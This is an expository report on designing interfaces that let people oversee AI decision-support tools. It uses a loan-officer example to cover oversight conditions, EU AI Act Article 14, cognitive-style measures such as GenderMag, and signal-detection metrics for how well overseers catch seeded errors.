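# Interface requirements for overseeing AI decision-support tools when users differ in cognitive style

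## What an overseer must be able to do, and how people differ

Decision-support tools are programs that give a person a recommendation, score or draft but leave the decision to that person. Banks use them to assess loan applications, hospitals to flag suspect areas on scans, and social services to rank cases by risk. Many newer tools use artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn patterns from past data. Their output is often right, but their makers cannot list in advance every way it will be wrong, so lawmakers and employers rely on people to catch the errors. Whether people catch them depends partly on the interface, meaning the screens, controls and messages through which they receive the tool's advice. An interface requirement states what the interface must let a given user do, in terms precise enough to test.

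*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. An overseer is therefore responsible for noticing when the tool is wrong and acting on it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give someone the job and train that person for it.

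In an invented example, a loan officer at a regional bank reviews about forty applications a day. Each file contains an application form, bank statements, tax returns and a credit history. An AI tool's recommendation to approve or refuse the loan appears at the top, with a score from 0 to 100. The officer can follow or override the recommendation, and must sign the decision before the applicant gets an answer.

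A loan officer is reviewing two applications that the tool recommends refusing. The first is from a roofer who earns little in winter and wants a van loan. The tool's score rests on the last three bank statements, which run from December to February. The roofer's tax returns, in the same file, show a similar dip every year, and the credit history shows no missed repayments. Refusing this loan would be overreliance, which means accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong. The second application is from a shop assistant whose supposed monthly salary comes from a second account in her own name. Approving it because the file looks tidy would be underreliance, which means rejecting the tool's advice when it is right. An officer who grows suspicious of every recommendation will make fewer errors of overreliance but more of underreliance, so neither rate alone shows whether oversight works.

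Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that this bias becomes more likely as the system performs better, because turning one's attention to other work is then rational. An officer who has found the tool right three hundred times in a row stops opening the tax returns. Overreliance can also have other causes, since an officer may search the whole file and still misjudge it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

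### Deciding and correcting

Writers on oversight often fail to distinguish making a decision with a tool's help from standing by to correct a system that would otherwise act by itself. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates the two by what would happen if the person did nothing. A "gate" is a person whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. A "switch" is a person outside a process that runs to its end by default, who can stop it, alter it or overturn the result. A loan officer who must sign every file is a gate. If the bank instead sent out the tool's refusals at midnight unless the officer vetoed them, the same officer would be a switch.

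Engineers have long ranked automation by level. On one well-known scale, a single step separates a computer that acts if the human approves from one that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role changes in kind at that step. The difference matters for an interface because an inattentive person who only has a veto lets errors through by doing nothing, while one who must approve still has to click, which leaves a record of approval even if they gave the decision no thought.

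For this reason, Baum and Laux deny that a gate is automatically an overseer. They define oversight as a corrective role held by someone whom the organisation has prepared to monitor and intervene, so a person who approves every output unread does not fill it. Most users of decision-support tools nevertheless hold both roles, because the classification depends on which process is being considered. The loan officer is a gate for the loan decision but can only correct the recommendation, which the tool produces whether or not anyone is at the desk. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist in the same position. She performs the task when she reads scans with the tool's help, and acts as an overseer when she overrides a false finding and reports the pattern to the developers. Users also hold both roles because the person already working on the case is often the only plausible candidate for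 overseer.

Familiarity with the work helps an officer who holds both roles, but it can also reduce the critical distance that a check requires, and the two roles may conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best applicants to interview and also correct unfairness in the ranking tool, when the only way to correct it is to invite people the tool ranked lower. At the bank, a daily quota of files would similarly undermine oversight by rewarding quick agreement. Oversight can also weaken gradually, which is harder to notice. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has, over years of alerts, come to resemble the system's predictions. She can still override the system, but her judgment is no longer independent of it. A loan officer who learned what a bad risk looks like from the tool's scores would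 have the same problem.

Baum and Laux propose two remedies, but concede that neither removes the tension. One is to add another overseer who is removed from individual cases. A risk manager who reviews a month of refusals together may notice that the list is full of roofers, gardeners and ski instructors, a pattern the officer could miss when looking at one case. The other is to design the interface to show when the user's judgment disagrees with an independent benchmark. Adding overseers carries its own risk, however. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

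### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they derive four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer needs a working way to approve the roofer. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a button that does nothing or an override that the back office routinely reverses. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily complete, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses and follow it through. Someone who is badly short of sleep lacks it, as does someone whose task is so dull that any normal mind would wander. The last condition, fitting intentions,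 requires that the person want to reduce the risks and give suitable weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseeing university admissions who meets every other condition but would use his position to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is effective if and only if all four conditions are met. The first three together also make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the officer's screen doesn't indicate that the score rests on three winter statements, and the officer has no other way of finding out, then the officer lacks epistemic access and on this account is not morally responsible for the roofer's refusal, whatever the job description says. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they say that how much knowledge or power is enough depends on the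 context.

According to the paper's overview, technical design, including the interface, can affect two of the four conditions, causal power and epistemic access. Options to intervene and settings that the user can adapt support causal power. Adaptable settings also support epistemic access, as do explanations of outputs, legible inputs and outputs, and a preselection of the cases that need review. The overview links self-control and intentions only to the person or the working environment. It is based on argument, and the paper calls for empirical research on parts of it.

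The division looks too strict even by the paper's own examples. Sterz and colleagues class the timing of the system's output, before or after people have made up their own minds, as environmental, but at the bank a software setting decides that. They also suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand, and such a report is usually an on-screen form. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, argue that interfaces must sustain motivation as well as understanding and control. In their workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Four small groups are too few to show how much a better interface would have improved their vigilance,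 but their experience suggests that designers should not ignore overseers' willingness to do the job. Overall, an interface can provide causal power and epistemic access directly. It can also strengthen or weaken the other two conditions, but it cannot change an overseer's sleep, pay or character.

"Epistemic access" is still too broad a term for writing requirements. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into three preconditions: the information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The roofer's file can fail on each of them. The tax returns are in another system, and the officer may miss the note "based on 3 months" because it appears in small grey type, or see it and think three months is the period of the loan. For intervention, Gaube and colleagues add that the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that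 the action must be feasible in the circumstances. An override that takes eleven minutes is not feasible for an officer with forty files a day.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a version of these demands law. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 covers their oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires developers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 3, the provider, who develops the system, builds some oversight measures into it and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the example, the deployer is the bank, which under Article 26 must also make sure its overseers have the necessary competence,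 training, authority and support.

Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They fall under three activities: understanding what the tool does and what its output means, questioning whether the advice holds for the case at hand, and correcting the outcome. The third column of the table follows Sterz and colleagues' reading of a late draft of the Act, whose five points match those in the current text.

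| Ability in Article 14(4) | Activity | Condition it serves | The loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Understanding; questioning when something looks odd | Epistemic access | Knows that the score covers three months, and notices a run of refused seasonal workers |
| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Questioning | Epistemic access, self-control | Opens the tax returns before agreeing |
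| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Understanding | Epistemic access | Knows whether a score of 38 is a probability or a rank |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Correcting | Causal power, self-control | Approves the roofer |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Correcting | Causal power, self-control | Suspends the tool after a faulty update, and open files go to manual review |

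Of the abilities an overseer needs, the list covers questioning least well. Point (b) is about remaining aware of automation bias, but an officer can be aware of it and still have no way to ask why the tool refused this roofer. Point (c) mentions interpretation tools, but only as an example of something to take into account. Sterz and colleagues note that the list also omits the system's input, although understanding the input can matter as much as understanding the output. The roofer's case depends on understanding the input. They also find it odd that the drafters singled out automation bias from the many biases and states, such as exhaustion, that affect overseers.

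There is no settled way for a provider to prove that an interface meets Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a continuing challenge to set standards for "effective" oversight or for how well an overseer must understand a system's limits. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff for *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, and likewise find that the Act gives providers limited operational guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and concern which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements themselves. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summary, the draft is clear that having a human in the process does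 not take a system out of the high-risk class. A bank therefore could not avoid the rules by having a loan officer involved.

The rules do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the rules will apply to the loan tool from December 2027. The Review also lists medical devices among the regulated products, so a diagnostic tool that forms part of such a device has until August 2028.

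### Cognitive style

The "natural persons" assigned to oversight under Article 14(4) differ in cognitive style, among other things, though the article does not mention such differences. Cognitive style is a person's usual way of taking in information and solving problems, as distinct from how well they do it. Suppose two officers at the bank catch equally many errors. One reads each file from start to finish before looking at the recommendation. Her colleague starts with the score, forms a suspicion and goes straight to the page that would confirm or dispel it. A screen that hides the score until the reader reaches the end of the file would suit her and get in his way. People also differ in their attitude to risk, here the risk of trying an unfamiliar control, and in need for cognition, which is how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists measure such tendencies with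 questionnaires and tests of varying quality.

Several other differences can look like style. Ability is how well someone performs, so more of it is better, whereas neither of the two officers' ways of reading files is inherently better. Expertise comes from training and practice in one field. An officer who knows the building trades expects a roofer's income to fall in winter, whatever the officer's style. Mood and exhaustion pass, while style is supposed to be fairly stable from week to week. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and dyslexia are neurodevelopmental conditions that clinicians diagnose, and they involve lasting difficulties with attention or reading. They can amount to disabilities, for which accessibility standards exist, and people who have them also differ in style among themselves. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An officer who skips the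 paragraph that explains a refusal may dislike long reasoning, may be at the end of a ten-hour shift, or may have dyslexia and find dense text slow to read. The bank's log would show the same skipped paragraph in each case, but a read-aloud function might help the officer with dyslexia and would do little for the tired one.

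## How cognitive styles are measured, and what the measures are worth

To find out whether an officer skips explanations because of her cognitive style, a bank would have to measure that style separately from her ability, experience and tiredness. Psychologists have been building measures of cognitive style since the 1940s. Some are tasks with right answers, and the score is taken to indicate style. Others are questionnaires in which people describe themselves. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its makers claim. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid, because people may describe themselves in the same mistaken way every time.

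Researchers often report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, a number that approaches 1 as people's answers to a scale's questions rise and fall together. By convention, 0.7 is acceptable and 0.8 is good. Alpha is calculated from answers given in a single sitting, so it cannot show whether a person would score the same a month later.

### Tasks with right answers

Herman Witkin's work on field dependence produced the Embedded Figures Test. The person looks at a simple shape and then has to find it in a complicated pattern that disguises it. The score depends on how fast the person finds the shapes or, in the group version, on how many they find before time runs out. Witkin described people who do well as field-independent, meaning they easily separate a detail from its surroundings. People who do poorly are called field-dependent and supposedly take in the whole. Scores are fairly consistent,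 but it is doubtful that they measure a style rather than an ability. High scorers also tend to do better on tests of spatial reasoning and general intelligence, and the test includes no task that would show the strengths of field-dependent people.

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, has a similar problem. It has three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The score is the number of correct answers, from 0 to 3, and is supposed to measure the tendency to stop and check a first impression.

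On the bat-and-ball question in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, people may give the wrong answer, 10 cents, because they didn't check it or because they checked but couldn't do the algebra. They may give the right answer, 5 cents, because they reflected, had seen the puzzle before, or were good enough with numbers to see it at once. In Frederick's data, scores correlated at a little over 0.4 with college entrance tests and a short intelligence test, but at only about 0.2 with need for cognition, so the test tracks ability more closely than the wish to think. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in 2011 that scores predicted mistakes on other reasoning problems even after they controlled for intelligence, which suggests that the test also measures something besides ability. But nobody can tell from one person's score how much of it reflects disposition and how much reflects skill.

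Some research on AI advice, such as *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024), treats intuitive and reflective decision makers as people with different cognitive styles. If a study separates these groups by puzzle scores, the "intuitive" group will probably also contain more people who find the task hard. They may need simpler information rather than a prompt to slow down.

### Questionnaires

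John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the 34-item Need for Cognition Scale in 1982, and two years later they and a colleague cut it to 18 items. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, such as that they prefer complex problems to simple ones or, scored in reverse, that thinking is not their idea of fun. The short version has an alpha of about 0.9. Its correlation with intelligence is positive but modest, so it separates enjoyment of thinking from skill better than the puzzles do. Its weakness is that it relies on self-report, and a loan officer hoping for promotion has a reason to claim that she loves hard problems.

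Seymour Epstein's Rational-Experiential Inventory has two scales. The rational scale grew out of the Need for Cognition Scale, and the experiential scale measures faith in intuition, with statements about trusting one's hunches. Epstein held that people reason and intuit in parallel, so one person can score high on both scales, and the two are almost uncorrelated. Researchers who measure only need for cognition are therefore wrong to label low scorers "intuitive", because people who dislike effortful thinking don't necessarily trust their hunches. In the later version of the inventory, respondents also rate how good they are at reasoning, so the scores partly reflect self-assessed ability.

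Only some of the instruments correlate with one another. Epstein's rational scale correlates with the need for cognition scale largely because it was derived from it. The Embedded Figures Test and the Cognitive Reflection Test both correlate with intelligence, so some of the correlation between them may reflect ability. People may be classed as "analytic" in one study for finding hidden triangles and in another for saying that they like puzzles, so results about one group do not automatically apply to the other.

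### The GenderMag survey

GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a method that helps software teams find usability faults. It describes users by five problem-solving styles. Each style is a continuous range with names only for its two ends (*An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles*, 2025). Two personas, or fictional users, called "Abi" and "Tim" represent the ends, and a third, "Pat", has a mixture of their styles.

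Hamid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *How to measure diversity actionably in technology*, published the survey that places real people on these ranges. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 9. The researchers reverse some ratings so that a high number always means closer to Tim, then add up the ratings for each style. In the table, the first alpha comes from 1,000 Microsoft customers surveyed in 2015. The second comes from Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025), in *What Needs Attention?*, who separately gave a shortened version of the survey to 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft.

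| Style | Abi's end | Tim's end | A statement, in paraphrase | Alpha, customers | Alpha, developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Prefers familiar features | Willing to try unproven ones | I avoid "advanced" buttons | Above 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Computer self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to use computers) | Lower than peers | Higher than peers | I can manage with only the built-in help | Above 0.8 | 0.80 |
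| Motivation | Uses technology to get a task done | Enjoys technology for its own sake | Trying unreleased technology is fun | Above 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Information processing | Gathers everything before acting | Follows the first promising lead | I collect the relevant details before deciding | Above 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Way of learning | Follows a set process | Tinkers | I explore features before I need them | 0.69 | 0.72 |

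These figures are acceptable, though lower than those for need for cognition. Choudhuri and colleagues also found that the five styles were statistically distinct from one another, but only after dropping one self-efficacy question and one information-processing question that did not fit the rest of their scales. This left information processing with only two questions. *Measuring SES-related traits relating to technology usage* (2025) similarly borrowed the self-efficacy and risk questions for a new survey and kept only some of them after validation. Anyone who gives the survey to loan officers should expect to check it again. The customer figures may also describe a longer questionnaire than the published one, since Microsoft's data scientists helped cut the number of questions.

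There is less evidence of validity. Hamid and colleagues compared survey answers with what people said aloud while using a piece of software, and 78 per cent of the remarks that revealed a style matched the speaker's survey result. Guessing between the two possible labels for each style would match about half. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers who enjoyed technology, felt confident with it or tolerated risk were more inclined to use generative AI. The links for information processing and way of learning were too weak to distinguish from chance. However, intending to use a tool does not show that someone will catch its errors. The six validation steps that Hamid and colleagues describe also do not include giving the same people the survey twice or comparing it with a test of ability, so it is unclear how stable the five styles are and how far self-efficacy simply reflects skill.

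### Cutting a score in two

Hamid and colleagues add up each person's ratings and split the group at the median, labeling everyone above it Tim-like and everyone below it Abi-like. Suppose the risk scores at the bank run from 3 to 27 with a median of 15. Officers who score 14 and 16 get opposite labels though their scores are close, while officers who score 16 and 27 get the same label.

Splitting people into two groups at the median also magnifies measurement error. If two equally good versions of a scale correlate at 0.7 and the scores follow a bell curve, about one person in four will change label from one version to the other. A median split shrinks correlations by about a fifth, so a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.24. The study loses as much precision as it would by discarding more than a third of its participants.

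A median depends on who else is in the group, so an officer who counts as Tim-like at her branch could, with the same answers, count as Abi-like among the developers who built the loan tool. Because the split always puts about half of a group on each side, it cannot show that a whole workforce is wary of unfamiliar controls. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, defend the split on the ground that knowing who is more or less risk-averse than others gives designers something to act on. That is a fair reason to use it to see which half of a tool's users struggles with a screen, but it doesn't justify giving an individual officer a different screen because of her label.

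Some researchers use even coarser categories. *From Generic to Personalized* (2026), a study of explanations for programmers, used five questions to assign each participant to one of the two personas. Few people match a persona on every style. Of the 987 women and men in Anderson and colleagues' sample, 83 had all five of Abi's styles.

### Gender and the five styles

GenderMag takes its name from a statistical difference between women and men. In that sample, 262 of the 518 women had three or more of Abi's styles, compared with 161 of the 469 men. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, but knowing a person's gender barely helps to predict their styles. Guessing that everyone in the sample had mostly Tim's styles would be right 57.1 per cent of the time, while guessing Abi's for the women and Tim's for the men would be right 57.8 per cent of the time.

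Gender differences in cognitive style also vary by style and age. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) describes all five styles as clustering by gender and cites several earlier studies, but Anderson and colleagues found no difference between women and men in information processing. Women and men aged 18 to 24 hardly differed in computer self-efficacy, but the gap widened in the older groups. Older men were more averse to risk than younger men, while the trend among women was the opposite.

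For these reasons a designer learns more from the styles than from gender. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) makes clear that GenderMag uses only the styles to find faults. Hamid and colleagues give the example of a feature that causes trouble for 67 per cent of women. From that figure a designer can tell that something is wrong, but not what to change or why the other 33 per cent had no trouble. If the bank found that officers who avoid unfamiliar controls never open the panel for testing a different income figure, it could help cautious men and women equally by adding a note that nothing they try there will alter the file.

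### The dispute over managers' styles

People hoped to fit decision tools to their users' styles long before today's AI. In the 1970s, companies were installing management information systems, which gave managers reports, and the first decision support systems, which let managers explore data and models themselves. In 1973, Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff proposed that research on such systems should consider the user's psychological type and how evidence is presented.

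The experiments that followed usually tested whether cognitive style affects what people do with a report. *Cognitive Style and the Acceptance of Management Science Recommendations*, from 1973, examined whether graduate students' and practising managers' willingness to accept analysts' recommendations depended on their own style and on that of the written report. *Cognitive and Personality Tests for the Design of Management Information Systems*, from 1977, went further and proposed measuring users' styles, along with traits such as resistance to change, as part of modifying a system. In the largest of these studies, *The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance*, from 1979, researchers used the Embedded Figures Test to divide 403 people into high and low "analytic" groups. The participants ranked five reports by expected difficulty and had 20 questions to answer. Because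 the test overlaps with ability, a better score for the high group would not be enough for a designer to decide which report to give to whom.

In *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs: Much ADO About Nothing?*, published in *Management Science*, Huber (1983) gave six grounds for concluding that the existing literature on cognitive style was an unsatisfactory basis for practical design guidelines and that further research was unlikely to provide a better one. He advised managers to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to base a system's design on paper-and-pencil tests of its users, and asked researchers whether the topic was a wise use of their resources.

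A designer who uses a style score to design a screen has to make at least four questionable assumptions. One is that the score measures a style. By the early 1980s researchers were using many instruments, with little theory behind them and often inadequate validation. Another is that people carry their style from one task to the next. *On human cognition and the design of information systems* later tested this kind of assumption on 101 people with four tasks each, and concluded in 1997 that style did not explain their performance. The mental processes they used on each task looked more promising as an explanation.

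A third assumption is that style affects which display works best for a person, not just how well they do overall. Thomas (1987), in *Management Information Systems Design Implications*, looked for this effect among graduate students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. He sorted them with the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that assigns people to personality types, and gave them problems presented in seven formats, including tables and graphs. He found no statistical relationship between type and presentation, but he saw trends in the data and thought his sample was too small to settle the question.

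Finally, the designer has to know how to respond to a difference in style. For the officer who goes straight to the score, the screen could show the score first to suit her habit or the file first to correct it. The bank cannot tell from her questionnaire which order will help her catch errors.

Huber's first conclusion holds if any one of these assumptions lacks support, which was easy to argue in 1983. His second conclusion was a forecast. *Research issues of internet-integrated cognitive style* (2012) found that researchers had lost interest in the topic for lack of usable results. This fits the forecast, but the evidence also will not improve if researchers leave the field. The article argued for reviving the work.

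Robey (1983) replied to Huber in the same issue with *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*. He agreed that style research had not produced satisfactory guidelines and would not, but he questioned several of Huber's arguments and thought awareness of style might be useful during system development. For instance, a developer who enjoys tinkering might remember that some loan officers will never press a button to find out what it does. The developer does not need any particular officer's test score to do this. GenderMag takes a similar approach when evaluators go through a design from Abi's point of view.

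### What would show that matching helps

Education had a parallel argument over learning styles, the idea that students learn best when teaching suits their preferred way of learning. Pashler, McDaniel, Rohrer and Bjork reviewed the evidence in *Learning Styles* (2008) and argued that a proper test must divide learners by style, randomly assign the members of each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. Matching teaching to style is worthwhile only if different methods work best for different groups. Almost no studies had used this design, and several of those that had contradicted the idea.

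The same standard applies to the loan tool. Suppose the bank randomly assigns each officer to a screen that opens with either the score or the file, and plants wrong recommendations among the applications. The table shows the share of planted errors that officers catch in two invented outcomes.

| | Score first | File first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A: officers who read everything | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome A: officers who follow the first lead | 75% | 55% |
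| Outcome B: officers who read everything | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome B: officers who follow the first lead | 50% | 60% |

In outcome A, the bank should consider giving the two groups different screens. In outcome B, one group catches more errors and gains more from the change, but everyone does better with the file first, so the bank has no reason to sort its staff by style. The groups differ in both outcomes, so a study that reports only a difference cannot show which one occurred.

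GenderMag does not depend on outcome A, because its aim is usually a single design that works for people at both ends of each range. According to *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, the principle is that technology that supports both Abi and Tim also supports everyone between them. To test that, researchers would have to check whether fixing a fault for one group creates one for another, and include people with mixed styles. An officer who reads everything but also likes to tinker might want to change the income figure while keeping the whole file in view, a need that a designer would not see from either persona.

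## How the quality of oversight is measured

To compare two interfaces for a lending tool, a bank has to count how many of the tool's errors its loan officers catch with each one. Its ordinary records don't contain that number. If an officer follows the tool's recommendation to refuse an applicant, the bank makes no loan and can't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. The log records how often officers override the tool, but an officer who overrides one recommendation in ten may be catching errors or choosing at random.

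The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Measuring that impact requires cases where the right outcome is already known.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that testers deliberately place among the tool's outputs. A bank might take 200 old files, have senior underwriters agree on the right decision for each, and make the tool's recommendation wrong on 20 of them. Its officers then work through the files without knowing which 20. Each decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the recommendation was right and whether the officer followed it.

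| | Officer overrides | Officer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | Error caught | Error missed |
| Tool is right | Right advice overridden | Right advice accepted |

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button and that every officer attended a course on automation bias, and still not know whether anyone would notice a wrong refusal. The test costs much more and needs people who can run experiments, and its result may not hold in another workplace or after an update to the tool. It also needs a right answer to compare decisions against. The roofer's tax returns provide one, but no decision can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the underwriters may disagree about which refusals are unfair.

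The planted errors should resemble the ones the tool makes. An income with an extra zero is easier to spot than a score based on only three winter statements. Officers may also check more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested. The bank can avoid this by planting the errors in daily work, as long as someone intercepts each affected decision before it reaches an applicant.

### Sensitivity and response bias

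Signal detection theory describes how well people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. For the loan officer, the signal is a wrong recommendation. Her hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct recommendations she overrides.

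The theory assumes that each file arouses some amount of suspicion in the officer, and that files with a wrong recommendation arouse more on average. The suspicion levels for the two kinds of file form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks, so it measures how well the officer can tell wrong advice from right. Response bias, written c, is the position of her threshold, the amount of suspicion at which she overrides the recommendation. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the peaks and positive when she needs more suspicion than that to override.

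Both numbers come from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for a share of one half, negative for smaller shares and positive for larger ones.

Suppose two officers take the test, and 20 of its 200 recommendations are wrong. Each decision is yes or no, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

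| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right advice overridden | 18 of 180 | 2 of 180 |
| Correct decisions | 176 (88%) | 186 (93%) |
| H | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| d′ | 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81 | −0.253 + 2.287 = 2.03 |
| c | −½ (0.524 − 1.282) = 0.38 | −½ (−0.253 − 2.287) = 1.27 |

The tool alone is right on 90 per cent of the files. Officer A lowers this figure, and Officer B raises it. Their sensitivity is nearly the same, and with only 20 planted errors the gap of 0.2 in d′ is well within chance. They differ in their threshold for overriding the tool. Officer B needs far more evidence, so she rarely overrides correct advice but misses 12 of the 20 errors.

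The percentage of correct decisions gives every mistake equal weight. Suppose instead that a missed error does r times as much damage as a wrong override. Officer A, with 6 missed errors and 18 wrong overrides, then has a damage total of 6r + 18. Officer B, with 12 missed errors and 2 wrong overrides, has a total of 12r + 2. Officer A's total is lower when r is above about 2.7. If the bank thinks a missed error does three times the damage of a wrong override, Officer A, whose decisions were 88 per cent correct, is the better overseer.

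The same reasoning gives the best threshold for overriding, depending on how serious a missed error is compared with a wrong override. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives this threshold from how common the signal is, how sensitive the observer is and the value of each outcome. In the example, there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one. If both mistakes are equally serious, an officer should override only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If a missed error is three times as serious as a wrong override, a ratio of 3 is enough. Officer A overrides at a ratio of about 2, which would be ideal if a missed error were 4.5 times as serious. Officer B overrides at a ratio of about 13, which would be ideal if a missed error were less serious than a wrong override.

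Somebody therefore has to set the cost ratio, and the parties may disagree on it. If the bank wrongly refuses the roofer a loan, it loses some interest, but he may lose his business.

The share of planted errors also affects which officer looks better. If the tool is wrong on 2 per cent of real files and both officers keep the same hit and false-alarm rates, a missed error has to be about 14.5 times as harmful as a wrong override before Officer A does better overall. A test with too many planted errors favours the suspicious officer. It may also make everyone more suspicious, because people learn to expect errors.

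Small tests also cause a technical problem. An officer who catches all 20 errors has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials, so her hit rate becomes 0.975. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses this correction for people judging photographs of hazards. Researchers who doubt the assumption of bell curves can use A′, a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on it, as *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) does.

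Response bias can change while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. People without AI were cautious about declaring a theme present, with an estimated response threshold (c) of 1.16. A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of the group without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no detectable difference to the threshold.

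In that experiment, a hit meant finding a theme, so the results show that people said yes more readily, not that they missed more of the AI's errors. Benk and Miller regard this shift as a bias that designers should prevent. Whether designers should prevent it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, since a lower threshold for saying yes can be an improvement for people who start out very cautious.

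### What the officer thought first

The four outcomes leave out whether the advice changed anybody's mind. Officer A missed six errors, but she might have made some of those mistakes without the tool. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take this into account. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found them in about ten of the 22 experiments that they reviewed. The officer first records her own decision, then sees the advice and decides again. Suppose that Officer A's 200 files came out like this:

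| Tool | Her first decision | What she does next | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Keeps it | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the tool's | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agrees with the tool | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the tool's | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps it | 18 |
| Right | Right | Agrees with the tool | 150 |

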